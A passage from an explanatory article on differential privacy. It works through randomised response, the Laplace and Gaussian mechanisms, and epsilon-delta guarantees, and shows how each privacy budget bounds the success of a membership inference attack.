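# Privacy budgets in practice: pure epsilon, epsilon-delta and Gaussian guarantees, and what each says about attack success

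## Differential privacy and the membership guess it limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. The output might be a count in a census table, an average in a medical study or a machine-learning model trained on many people's records. Whoever runs the computation adds random noise to the output. A number called the privacy budget, usually written ε (epsilon), sets the limit, and a smaller ε lets one person's data change the output less. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues presented the definition at a conference in 2006 and published a revised journal version of the paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, in 2017. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted differential privacy.

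### What a release can leak

Before differential privacy, organisations that wanted to share personal data usually removed the names first. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes two cases where this failed. After AOL released search logs, the New York Times identified some of the searchers, and two researchers re-identified people in the dataset behind the Netflix Challenge, a public contest. Those releases contained individual records, but summary statistics can also reveal personal data. Researchers have identified participants in genetic studies from published frequencies of gene variants, and have rebuilt individual census records from published tables.

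Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, give an example of how a total can expose one person. Employees answer yes or no to whether they feel supported by their manager, and the manager receives the number of each answer. If the manager is sure that everyone except one person will answer yes, a single "no" must be that person's. Because the totals are exact, they reveal this person's answer even though they contain no names.

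Suppose that software adds a random number to each total before the manager sees it. A reported "no" might be a true zero that the noise pushed up, so the totals can change the manager's suspicion only a little. In the simplest form of the guarantee, with ε = 0.1, a manager who starts out 50% sure ends up between 48% and 52% sure, whatever the totals show.

Adding a little noise to each answer stops protecting the data if the questions keep coming. Dwork and colleagues recount a 2003 result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim in which an attacker can ask for the count in any subset of a database. Unless the noise on each answer is large, the attacker can rebuild the database almost exactly, with errors in perhaps 0.01% of the entries. Privacy is described as a budget because every answer uses some of it up.

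Trained models also leak information about their training data. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that attackers try to recover from a model: whether a given record was in the training data, an unknown attribute of a person in it, and the record itself. Trying to find out whether a record was in the data is called a membership inference attack, and most of the theory of privacy budgets concerns this attack.

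### Mechanisms, neighbours and sensitivity

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output, such as a noisy count or a trained model. The randomness is essential because a deterministic procedure whose output depends on the data must give different outputs on some pair of datasets that differ in one person. Anyone who sees the output can then tell with certainty which of the two was used.

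A differential privacy guarantee compares a mechanism's behaviour on two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one person's data. In one common definition, add-or-remove, one dataset has one more record than the other. In another, replacement, both have the same number of records but one record is replaced. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a mechanism with budget ε under the add-or-remove definition may have a budget as large as 2ε under the replacement definition. Budgets that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

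The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Kazan and colleagues note that real deployments often protect either one user or one user's activity on a single day. For pure ε guarantees, the budget grows in proportion to the number of records that change, so a mechanism that protects each user-day at ε may protect a month of someone's activity only at 30ε.

Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the released quantity, and the data holder scales the noise to it. A count has sensitivity 1, because adding a person changes it by at most 1. A total of salaries has no finite sensitivity until someone caps the salaries. When the output has several numbers, the changes can be combined in more than one way. For example, moving one person between age brackets in a table of counts changes two counts by 1 each. The L1 norm adds the absolute changes and gives 2, while the L2 norm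 takes the square root of the sum of their squares and gives about 1.41. Different kinds of noise are scaled to different norms, which becomes important for models with millions of parameters.

### Randomised response, worked through

The easiest mechanism to follow is a survey technique that Stanley Warner described in 1965, in *Randomized Response*. The interviewer asks a question that respondents would rather not answer honestly. Each respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. With probability 3/4 it points to "true" and the respondent answers truthfully; otherwise the respondent gives the opposite answer.

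Suppose Ana is asked whether she has evaded taxes. If the true answer is yes, she reports yes with probability 3/4. If it is no, she reports yes with probability 1/4. A yes report is therefore three times as likely when the true answer is yes, and a no report is three times as likely when it is no. A pure ε guarantee caps this ratio at e^ε for every possible output. Here e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. Dwork and colleagues make ε adjustable in this mechanism by having the respondent tell the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). That is 75% at ε = ln 3, 52.5% at ε = 0.1, and 95% at ε = 3.

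Someone who knows nothing else about Ana, and so starts at even odds on her true answer, should believe the report and will be right 75% of the time. Someone with good reason to think that only one person in ten evades tax starts at odds of 1 to 9 that Ana does. A yes report triples those odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, so "no" is still the better guess. The 75% figure is for even odds, and the budget alone does not determine how confident a particular guesser should be after seeing the report.

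The interviewer still learns about the population. If 40% of reports are yes, the true share is about 30%, because 3/4 of 30% plus 1/4 of 70% makes 40%. But the estimate is less precise than one from the same number of direct, truthful answers. Warner calculated that with an evenly split population, this version needs about 400 respondents to get the standard deviation of the estimate down to 0.05, while 100 direct, truthful answers would be enough.

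### The guess as a test between two datasets

Ana's two possible answers define two neighbouring datasets that differ in one entry, and the guesser must decide which of them produced the report. A membership inference attack has the same form. One dataset contains the target's record, the other does not, and the attacker guesses "member" or "non-member" from the output. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test, and two rates describe how good it is. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack labels "member", and the true-positive rate is the share of members that it labels "member". The false-negative rate, the share of members that the attack misses, is 1 minus the true-positive rate.

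In the survey, "yes" corresponds to "member". A guesser who believes every report has a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. A guesser who wants to accuse fewer innocent people can say yes after only 40% of the yes reports, which cuts the false-positive rate to 10% and the true-positive rate to 30%. A guesser who wants to miss fewer evaders can say yes after every yes report and some of the no reports. Because a report has only two values, an attack is defined by how often it says yes after a yes report and how often it does so after a no report. This makes it possible to write down the best that any attack can do.

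| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate | Lowest false-negative rate | False-negative rate when guessing blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 55% | 85% | 15% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The trade-off curve shows the lowest false-negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false-positive rate. It falls steeply in a straight line from 100% to a corner where both error rates are 25%, then falls gently to zero. Blind guessing gives the diagonal above it. The closer a mechanism's curve lies to that diagonal, the less its output helps an attacker.

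Up to the corner, the true-positive rate is always three times the false-positive rate. If members and non-members are equally likely, a "yes" is therefore right three times in four, however often the guesser says it. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives the general bound that, at the same even odds, an attack's "yes" guesses are right at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of the time under a pure ε guarantee. Mechanisms that add Gaussian noise have no such bound, which causes much of the difficulty in reporting their budgets.

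When the output can be more than yes or no, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from classical statistics gives the best attack. The attacker computes how much more likely the observed output is with the record than without it, and guesses "member" when that ratio exceeds a threshold. Varying the threshold traces out the curve.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved that under a pure ε guarantee no test has a true-positive rate above e^ε times its false-positive rate. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved the converse as well. A mechanism satisfies the pure guarantee exactly when, for every test between neighbouring datasets, the false-positive rate plus e^ε times the false-negative rate is at least 1, and the same holds with the two rates swapped. They also proved this for guarantees with an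 additive allowance δ, where 1 − δ replaces the 1. At the corner of Ana's curve, both error rates are 1/4 and e^ε is 3, so the sum is 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1, the minimum allowed. Randomised response therefore leaks as much as its ε permits, and every other mechanism with ε = ln 3 has a trade-off curve on or above this one.

Dong and colleagues made the curve itself the guarantee. The data holder chooses a curve, and a mechanism qualifies if no attack on any pair of neighbours gets below it. They worried that reducing the curve to one or two numbers loses information too early, particularly when an analyst combines many releases. They also take "Alice is present" as the hypothesis under test, so their false positive is a mistaken "absent". The guarantee holds in both directions, so this choice doesn't change the limits.

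### The strong adversary

The usual analysis assumes a strong adversary who knows how the mechanism works, the target's record and every other record in the dataset, but not whether the target's record was included.

Knowing other people's answers doesn't help an attacker against randomised response, because each report depends on only one person's answer, but it helps a great deal against a noisy count. If the attacker knows that exactly 40 of the other respondents answered yes, and the published noisy count is 41.3, subtracting 40 leaves 1.3, which is Ana's 0 or 1 plus the noise. An attacker without that knowledge would also be uncertain about the 40. Analyses of noisy model training make the same subtraction. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), the attacker learns the sum of all the other examples' contributions at every training step.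 Subtracting that sum leaves either pure noise or noise plus the target's contribution. According to the paper, no realistic attacker has this information, and the assumption is there to simplify the proofs.

One reason to grant the attacker this knowledge is that they may acquire it later. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that someone may publish a dataset containing the missing facts after it is too late to retract the release. A guarantee that depends on what people do not know today can therefore fail without the data holder doing anything. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) adds that differential privacy also puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, and that it measures what an algorithm leaks rather than describing a property of the data.

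The other reason is about what should count as a leak. Dwork and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows that Alice smokes. A study then finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The attacker has learned something about Alice, but would have learned it even if she had stayed out of the study. Assuming the attacker already has all the other records removes this kind of learning from the calculation and leaves only what Alice's own record reveals.

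Some researchers have concluded that differential privacy only works if the attacker is this strong, or if people's records are statistically independent. Others deny that it assumes either. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, attribute the disagreement to a confusion between causation and correlation. In their example, a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, both join a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose, in the extreme case, that their true answers always match and that both use the spinner above. Two yes reports are then nine times as likely if Ada has the disease as if she does not, so a guesser who starts at 50% ends at 90%, above the 75% limit that ε = ln 3 seemed to set. The guarantee still holds, because changing Ada's entry alone shifts the probability of any output by a factor of at most 3. The rest of the evidence comes from Byron's entry.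 A strong adversary already knows Byron's answer and so learns nothing more from his report.

The definition of differential privacy compares outputs on two fixed datasets and involves no attacker. Assumptions come in when the guarantee is translated into what somebody can learn, and assuming a strong adversary is one of several approaches that work. Kazan and colleagues describe two others and regard none of the three as generally best. One assumes that records are independent, which would be a poor fit for data on a contagious disease. The other compares the attacker's beliefs with what they would have been if the target had stayed out of the dataset.

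Differential privacy's guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes a strong adversary. Most real attackers know less, as *Statistical Privacy* (2025) observes, so the trade-off curve gives an upper limit on their success rather than a prediction.

For Ana's survey, ε = ln 3 fixes the entire curve, and with it the chances of any guesser whose starting odds are known. Few mechanisms in use are described this completely by a single ε. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, warn that the single (ε, δ) pair usually reported for a privately trained model can fail to exclude highly accurate attacks that a fuller analysis rules out. So anyone reading a published budget has to ask how closely it describes the mechanism and what it implies about how often an attacker can be right.

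## The Laplace mechanism and its pure epsilon guarantee

A spinner can protect a yes-or-no answer, but most published statistics are counts, totals and averages. Dwork and colleagues protected such numbers by adding noise from the Laplace distribution. A single ε describes the mechanism's guarantee, and the mathematics is simple enough to check that guarantee against the best possible attack.

### The definition and the noise

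A mechanism M gives a pure ε guarantee (ε-DP for short) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E].

The condition applies to the two datasets in either order, so the ratio of the two probabilities always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Dwork and colleagues called ε the leakage. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so at ε = 0.01 changing one record makes any output at most about 1% more or less likely. This approximation soon fails as ε grows, and the upper limit on the ratio is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3 and 22,000 at ε = 10.

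To release a number f(x), the Laplace mechanism adds a random draw from a distribution whose density at y is e^(−|y|/b)/(2b). The density peaks sharply at zero and falls by the same factor with each step of a given length away from it. The scale b sets how quickly it falls, and the standard deviation is √2 × b. The data holder sets b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity of f. A count has Δ = 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1 and the noise stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the noise stays within 30 of zero 95% of the time.

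The noise added to a count does not depend on the data or on the number of people in it, so an error of 3 matters in a count of 50 but is negligible in a count of five million. For an average, the sensitivity shrinks as the dataset grows. Replacing one of 10,000 salaries capped at $200,000 changes their average by at most $20, so the noise scale at ε = 1 is $20. Some complicated quantities also have low sensitivity. One example in the 2006 paper is the minimum number of links that must be removed to disconnect a social network, which changes by at most 1 when one link changes.

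When the output has several numbers, the data holder adds independent Laplace noise to each and measures Δ in the L1 norm. For a table of counts by age bracket, Δ is 2 however many brackets there are, so every cell gets noise of scale 2/ε. In the earlier framework that Dwork and colleagues improved on, the noise in each cell grew with the square root of the number of cells.

### Why the ratio never exceeds e^ε

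The proof takes a few lines. Fix any output t. Its density is e^(−|t − f(x)|/b)/(2b) on dataset x, and the same expression with f(x′) on dataset x′. Dividing one by the other cancels the constants and leaves

e^((|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|)/b).

By the triangle inequality, the distances from t to f(x) and to f(x′) differ by at most |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is at most Δ. The ratio of the densities at t is therefore at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε. Since this holds for every output t, integrating the densities over any set E shows that the mechanism meets the definition. When f returns several numbers, their ratios multiply and the exponents add, so the bound depends on the sum of the absolute changes, which is why Laplace noise uses the L1 norm.

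In Ana's example, the attacker knows that the true count is 41 if Ana's yes is in the data and 40 if it is not. Suppose ε = 1 and the published count is 41.3. That is 0.3 away from 41 and 1.3 away from 40, so it is e^(1.3 − 0.3) = e, or about 2.7, times as likely with Ana's record as without it. A published count of 45 or 1,000 gives the same ratio, because each is 1 closer to 41 than to 40. Every count below 40 gives a ratio of 1/e.

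The evidence is weaker when the published count falls between 40 and 41, which happens about 32% of the time whether or not Ana is in the data. The ratio is e^0.6, about 1.8, at 40.8. At 40.5 it is 1, so the attacker learns nothing about Ana from that output.

### Hit rates and beliefs

An attack is a set of outputs that the attacker will label "member". Applied to that set, the definition of ε-DP gives the bound that Wasserman and Zhou derived, in which the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. Kulynych and Honkela use this bound as their definition of ε-DP. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can catch at most 2.7% of members. The false-negative rate has a matching limit, so even an attacker who wrongly labels half of all non-members must miss at least 18.4% of members.

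ε also limits how much the output can change an attacker's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership after seeing the output equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two densities. The odds therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the attacker believed before. An attacker who starts with probability p ends with at most p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)). The limits at ε = 1 are:

| Belief before the release | Lowest possible belief after | Highest possible belief after |
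|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 23.2% |
| 37.8% | 18.2% | 62.2% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 90% | 76.8% | 96.1% |

An attacker's 50% belief can rise to at most 73.1%. With Laplace noise, the belief reaches that limit whenever the published count is 41 or more.

At ε = 1, an attacker's belief can rise by at most 24.5 percentage points, and this largest rise starts from a belief of 37.8%. Kazan and colleagues proved that in general the largest rise starts from a belief of 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) and equals (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). A data holder can use this formula to choose ε without guessing what attackers believe. For instance, keeping every possible change below 5 points requires an ε of about 0.2.

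Kazan and colleagues proved that a mechanism gives a pure ε guarantee exactly when no attacker's belief can move by more than the number of points in their formula, for any dataset, target and starting belief. The same is true of the relative limit, under which the belief afterwards is at most e^ε times the belief before. Limiting relative change at every starting belief is thus the same as limiting absolute change. This answers some critics of differential privacy, who argue that it controls the wrong thing because it limits the relative change in risk. Someone whose risk of exposure goes from 1% to 2.7% may not care that it has almost tripled, while someone whose risk is already high may care a great deal about a few more points. The critics' concern still applies to the size of ε, since many people would consider a 24.5-point change large.

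The relative limit is close to exact only for targets whom the attacker thought unlikely to be members. At ε = 1, a belief of 1% can grow by a factor of at most 2.67, which is close to the limit of e, but a belief of 50% can grow by a factor of at most 1.46.

All these limits on belief assume the strong adversary. An attacker who knows less can learn more from the release, as the example of Ada and Byron showed. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) explains that no mechanism can release anything useful and still keep every attacker's beliefs close to what they were before the release. It instead compares what the attacker concludes from the release with what they would conclude from one that left out the target's record.

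Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) apply this comparison to the 2020 US census in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. They imagine a woman called Jessie whose record raises the number of 52-year-old women from 522 to 523. If the Census Bureau published the exact count, how much it revealed about her age would depend on what the attacker knows and how the attacker reasons. Once the Bureau adds noise, either true count can produce a published 523. The Bureau then only has to compare how often each count produces that result, which requires no assumption about the attacker.

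### The best attack on Laplace noise

These limits hold for every mechanism with a pure ε guarantee. How closely they describe the Laplace mechanism depends on its own trade-off curve.

Suppose the target's record raises the true answer by the full sensitivity Δ. Subtracting the answer without the record from the output and dividing by b gives Laplace noise of scale 1, centred at 0 without the record and at ε with it. The ratio of the density with the record to the density without it never falls as the output rises, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best attack is to guess "member" when the rescaled output exceeds a threshold t. Let α be the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate.

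- If t is at least ε, then α = e^(−t)/2 and β = 1 − e^(ε − t)/2. Substituting the first into the second gives β = 1 − e^ε·α. This covers every α up to e^(−ε)/2.
- If t is between 0 and ε, then α is still e^(−t)/2 but β = e^(t − ε)/2. Since e^t = 1/(2α), this gives β = e^(−ε)/(4α), for α between e^(−ε)/2 and 1/2.
- If t is below 0, then α = 1 − e^t/2 and β = e^(t − ε)/2, so β = e^(−ε)(1 − α), for α above 1/2.

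Dong and colleagues give the same three pieces. The curve that ε alone implies is the larger of 1 − e^ε·α and e^(−ε)(1 − α), two straight lines that meet at a corner where both error rates are 1/(1 + e^ε). The Laplace curve follows the first line until α = e^(−ε)/2, then bends above the corner and joins the second line at α = 1/2. At ε = 1 the two curves compare as follows.

| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate against Laplace noise | Highest true-positive rate that ε = 1 permits |
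|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 18.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 26.9% | 65.8% | 73.1% |
| 30.3% | 69.7% | 74.4% |
| 40% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 75% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

An attacker who wants few false accusations guesses "member" only when the published count is well above 41, where the density ratio is at its limit, so the ε bound is exact for this attacker. An attacker who wants to catch more members has to lower the threshold to between 40 and 41, where each output is weaker evidence and the bound is loose. The gap between the bound and the attacker's true positive rate is largest at the bound's corner, where it reaches 7.3 points.

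Despite this looseness in the middle, the data holder could not have quoted a smaller pure ε, because the Laplace mechanism has no pure guarantee below ε = Δ/b. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) derives the additive allowance δ needed for each smaller ε.

A common summary of an attack's success is its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. By this measure, the best attack on Ana's count guesses "member" when the published count is above 40.5, halfway between the two possible true counts. At ε = 1 it correctly identifies 69.7% of members and wrongly flags 30.3% of non-members, so its advantage is 0.393. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (Ghazi and Issa, 2023) gives the general formula for this advantage under Laplace noise, 1 − e^(−ε/2). The ε guarantee alone allows an advantage of up to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.462 at ε = 1.

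If members and non-members are equally common, these two advantages correspond to guessing right 69.7% and 73.1% of the time. Gomez and colleagues plotted both curves at ε = 1 and judged the fit tight by eye. Their measure of the error, which they call regret, is the same difference of 3.43%. Reporting ε therefore loses little for a single Laplace release at this budget, but it loses more at some other budgets, as the table shows for a count.

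| ε | 95% of published counts are within | Advantage of the best attack on Laplace noise | Largest advantage that ε permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.221 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.713 | 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.918 | 0.987 |

The gap between the two figures is widest near ε = 2.5. Both are close to ε/2 at small budgets and approach 1 at large ones because hardly any protection is left.

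### Mechanisms that use the whole budget

Randomised response reaches the bound at every ε, so no tighter bound holds for all pure ε mechanisms, though the bound is loose for the Laplace mechanism.

Kairouz and colleagues proved a stronger result, which Ghazi and Issa build on. For any pair of neighbouring datasets, someone who has only a randomised-response report with budget ε can use it to imitate any mechanism with a pure ε guarantee. To imitate the noisy count, they need a report that gives a noisy answer to whether Ana is in the data. Let p₁ be the density of the noisy count with Ana's record and p₀ the density without it. If the report is yes, they draw a number from the density (e^ε·p₁ − p₀)/(e^ε − 1). If it is no, they draw from the same expression with p₀ and p₁ swapped. Neither density can be negative, because no output is more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on the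 other. Averaged over the randomness in the report, the number drawn has density p₁ when Ana is in the data and p₀ when she is not.

With Laplace noise, a yes report always becomes a number above 40, and a no report always becomes a number below 41. A number above 41 must therefore have come from a yes, and a number below 40 from a no. Numbers in between could have come from either, and this loss of information accounts for the whole difference between the two trade-off curves.

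Adding noise to a number can also use up the full privacy budget. Quan Geng and Pramod Viswanath proposed the staircase mechanism, which draws noise from a density that is flat within each step and drops by a factor of e^ε from one step to the next. In one version for counts, the top step runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and every later step is 1 wide. Shifting this density by 1 moves each output up or down one step, so every output is either e^ε or e^(−ε) times as likely with the record as without it. Ghazi and Issa calculate that this version reaches the full (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) that ε allows. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a more general result that for every symmetric trade-off curve other than the one for blind guessing, some noise distribution matches the curve exactly.

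Laplace noise gives more privacy than staircase noise but less accuracy. For both, the best attacker's advantage equals the probability that the noise is between −0.5 and 0.5, which is also the probability that rounding the published count to the nearest whole number gives the true count. At ε = 1, this probability is 39.3% with Laplace noise and 46.2% with staircase noise.

The bend in the Laplace curve reappears when a guarantee covers several people at once. Suppose a mechanism gives each person a pure guarantee at ε = 0.25. Under the usual rule, a group of four has a guarantee at ε = 1, which permits an advantage of 0.462. Dong and colleagues found the exact limit for groups. For four people, it is within 0.005 of the Laplace curve at ε = 1 everywhere, so it permits an advantage of only about 0.39. As the group grows and each person's ε shrinks in proportion, the limit converges to the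 Laplace curve. Dong and colleagues add that no choice of ε and δ reproduces that curve.

### A guarantee without exceptions

Dwork and colleagues chose a stronger condition than cryptographers often use. The weaker one requires only that two output distributions be close overall, which limits the attacker's advantage. Their 2006 paper illustrates the weakness of this condition with a data holder who has n records, picks one person at random and publishes that person's record in full. Changing any one record changes the distribution of outputs by only 1/n, so with a million people an attacker's advantage is one in a million, yet every release exposes somebody completely. The pure guarantee rules this mechanism out. Once a person's record has changed, the old version can never be published, so the ratio between the probabilities of publishing it before and after the change is infinite.

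Cryptographers usually solve this by requiring a far smaller distance, too small to notice, but that does not work for statistics. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people and ε = 0.0001. Replacing all 1,000 records, one at a time, would make any output at most e^0.1 times as likely, an increase of about 10%. Each output would be about as likely for any 1,000 people, so it would reveal almost nothing about the people in the data. Since a useful release has to leak a noticeable amount, Dwork and colleagues wanted a condition that limits the leak for every output.

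A data holder with a pure guarantee can tell participants that the limit applies to whatever number is released, however unusual it is. Nobody can weaken the limit by processing the output further, and the budgets of separate releases add together. Kifer and colleagues consider pure ε the strongest of the common variations and easy to analyse in terms of both error rates and beliefs, but they warn that it can overstate the risk, even against extremely powerful attackers.

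Dwork and colleagues wrote that the strict condition sacrifices very little accuracy, which is fair for a single count. They also proved that the loss can be large for a data holder who publishes one noisy dataset for everyone to use. Suppose each record has d yes-or-no attributes, and consider counts of people with an odd number of yeses among some chosen attributes, where the choice may differ from person to person. Each count has a sensitivity of 1, so a server that answers questions as they arrive can answer any one of them with an error of about 1/ε. But unless the number of people grows exponentially with d, for at least two-thirds of these counts a dataset published once looks almost the same whether everyone qualifies or nobody does.

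The theorem depends on requiring the limit to hold for every output. If exceptions were allowed, one could publish m randomly chosen records in full, and anyone could then estimate any one of these counts with an error of about n/√m, even for a modest m. This is not an attractive alternative, since the strict definition was meant to exclude such releases.

Another drawback of Laplace noise is that large errors are more common than with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. A pure ε guarantee requires the noise density to fall by a factor of at most e^ε over each step of length Δ, however far it is from zero. The density of Laplace noise falls at exactly this rate. The density of Gaussian noise falls faster the further it is from zero, so very large errors are much rarer. Laplace noise is more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 1,200 draws, and Gaussian noise about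 once in 1.7 million.

The pure definition excludes Gaussian noise for the same reason. If the data holder had protected Ana's count with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation as Laplace noise at ε = 1, about 1.4, a published count of 50 would be about 116 times as likely with her record as without it. The ratio grows without limit as the count rises, so no finite ε bounds it, even though a count of 50 or more would occur only about once in ten billion releases with Ana's record in the data.

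## What delta adds, and how little one epsilon-delta pair says

Gaussian noise fails to give a pure ε guarantee only because of extreme outputs that the data holder would almost never publish. It can meet a looser guarantee that lets each probability exceed the pure limit by a small fixed amount, δ (delta). Budgets for privately trained models usually include a δ, and Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misinterpret it.

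### The definition and the Gaussian mechanism

A mechanism M gives an epsilon-delta guarantee, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

When δ = 0, this is the pure guarantee. Allard's *(ε,δ)-Differential Privacy* traces the (ε,δ) definition to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors. The pure version appeared the same year.

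The Gaussian mechanism releases f(x) plus a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the output has several numbers, each gets its own draw, and the data holder scales σ to the L2 sensitivity Δ. For a count that Ana's record raises from 40 to 41, dividing the two densities at a published value t gives a ratio of

e^((t − 40.5)/σ²).

Under Gaussian noise, unlike Laplace noise, the ratio grows without limit as the published count rises. If σ = 2, a published count of 45 is 3.1 times as likely with Ana's record as without it, a count of 50 is 11 times as likely, and a count of 60 is 131 times as likely. For any ε the data holder chooses, the ratio exceeds e^ε at every count above 40.5 + 4ε.

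The natural logarithm of this ratio is the privacy loss of an output. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, use the fact that under Gaussian noise the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ². For Ana's count at σ = 2, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so large losses are possible but very rare.

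### What δ measures

People often explain δ as the probability that something goes wrong. This is exactly right for a mechanism that publishes each person's full record with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing about them. One person's presence affects the output only if their record is published, so it changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ, and the mechanism satisfies (0, δ)-DP. With a million people and δ = 10^-5, it publishes about ten full records.

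*What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) describes a mechanism that publishes a random fraction δ of the records. *Almost differential privacy*, a blog post by Ted, describes one that outputs the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database otherwise. Both satisfy (0, δ)-DP, so the definition does not distinguish a near-certain leak of a few records from a tiny chance of leaking everything.

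The Gaussian mechanism behaves quite differently from the lottery. At σ = 2, Ana's noisy count satisfies (2, 10^-5)-DP, and so does the lottery at δ = 10^-5, because a guarantee at ε = 0 also holds at any larger ε. The ratio for the noisy count exceeds e² when the published value is above 48.5. This happens in 8.8 of every 100,000 releases with Ana's record and 1.07 of every 100,000 without it. If δ were 0, the definition would allow at most e² × 1.07, or 7.9, of every 100,000 with her record. The remaining 0.9 in 100,000 is the δ that the mechanism needs.

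The probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε is about nine times δ, but the excess is usually small. The likelihood ratio passes 20 only about once in 200 million releases. Gaussian noise can produce any number from either dataset, so the ratio is never infinite and the attacker never becomes certain.

In *The privacy loss random variable*, Ted explains δ as a weighted sum. Each output whose ratio r exceeds e^ε contributes its probability times a weight of 1 − e^ε/r, which is near zero when r is just above e^ε and reaches 1 when r is infinite. In an example with Gaussian noise of variance 3 and ε = ln 3, the ratio exceeds e^ε for about 5% of outputs, but δ is only 1.1%. In the lottery, every bad output has an infinite ratio, so δ equals the probability of failure.

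Some useful mechanisms also fail outright with probability δ. Suppose a survey asks people to name their favourite colour in their own words, and only one person writes "ultramarine". If the published table lists ultramarine, that person must have taken part, however noisy its count is. To prevent this, Ted adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ln 3 to each count and drops every colour whose noisy count is below 5. Ultramarine still appears if its noise is 4 or more, which has a probability of 0.6%. Raising the threshold to 15 cuts this to about one in ten million, but it also drops more of the rare answers.

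For every mechanism, δ is an upper limit on the chance that the output proves a person's record was in the data. Let E be the set of outputs that are possible with Ana's record and impossible without it. The probability of E without her record is 0, so by the definition its probability with her record is at most δ. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* accordingly describes δ as the maximal probability of infinite privacy loss.

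(ε, δ)-DP does not mean that a pure ε guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* notes that this reading describes probabilistic differential privacy, a stricter definition. In Kazan and colleagues' survey example, a pure guarantee at ε = 0.1 always keeps the manager's 50% belief between 48% and 52%. At (0.1, 10^-7), they could promise that range only with a probability of at least 99%, whereas the mistaken reading implies that the belief would leave it in at most one release in ten million.

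The stricter definition also has a defect, which explains why hardly anybody uses it. Throwing away information can raise the probability of failure. Ana's spinner can illustrate this, following an example from Kifer and colleagues. Suppose Ana evaded taxes and answers the tax question twice, with a separate spin each time. A failure occurs when her reports are more than twice as likely under the true answer as under the other answer. Two yes reports are nine times as likely, and they come up with probability 9/16, or 56%. One yes and one no cancel out. If someone throws away the second report, a single yes is still three times as likely, and it comes up 75% of the time, so the probability of failure has risen. The δ in (ε, δ)-DP does not have this problem. At ε = ln 2, it falls from 0.44 for two reports to 0.25 for one.

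Confusing the two definitions also wastes accuracy. The textbook rule for Gaussian noise sets σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, for ε below 1. It relies on keeping the probability of exceeding ε below δ, which is sufficient but, as Ana's count shows, not necessary. Balle and Wang derived the exact condition, which holds for every ε:

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

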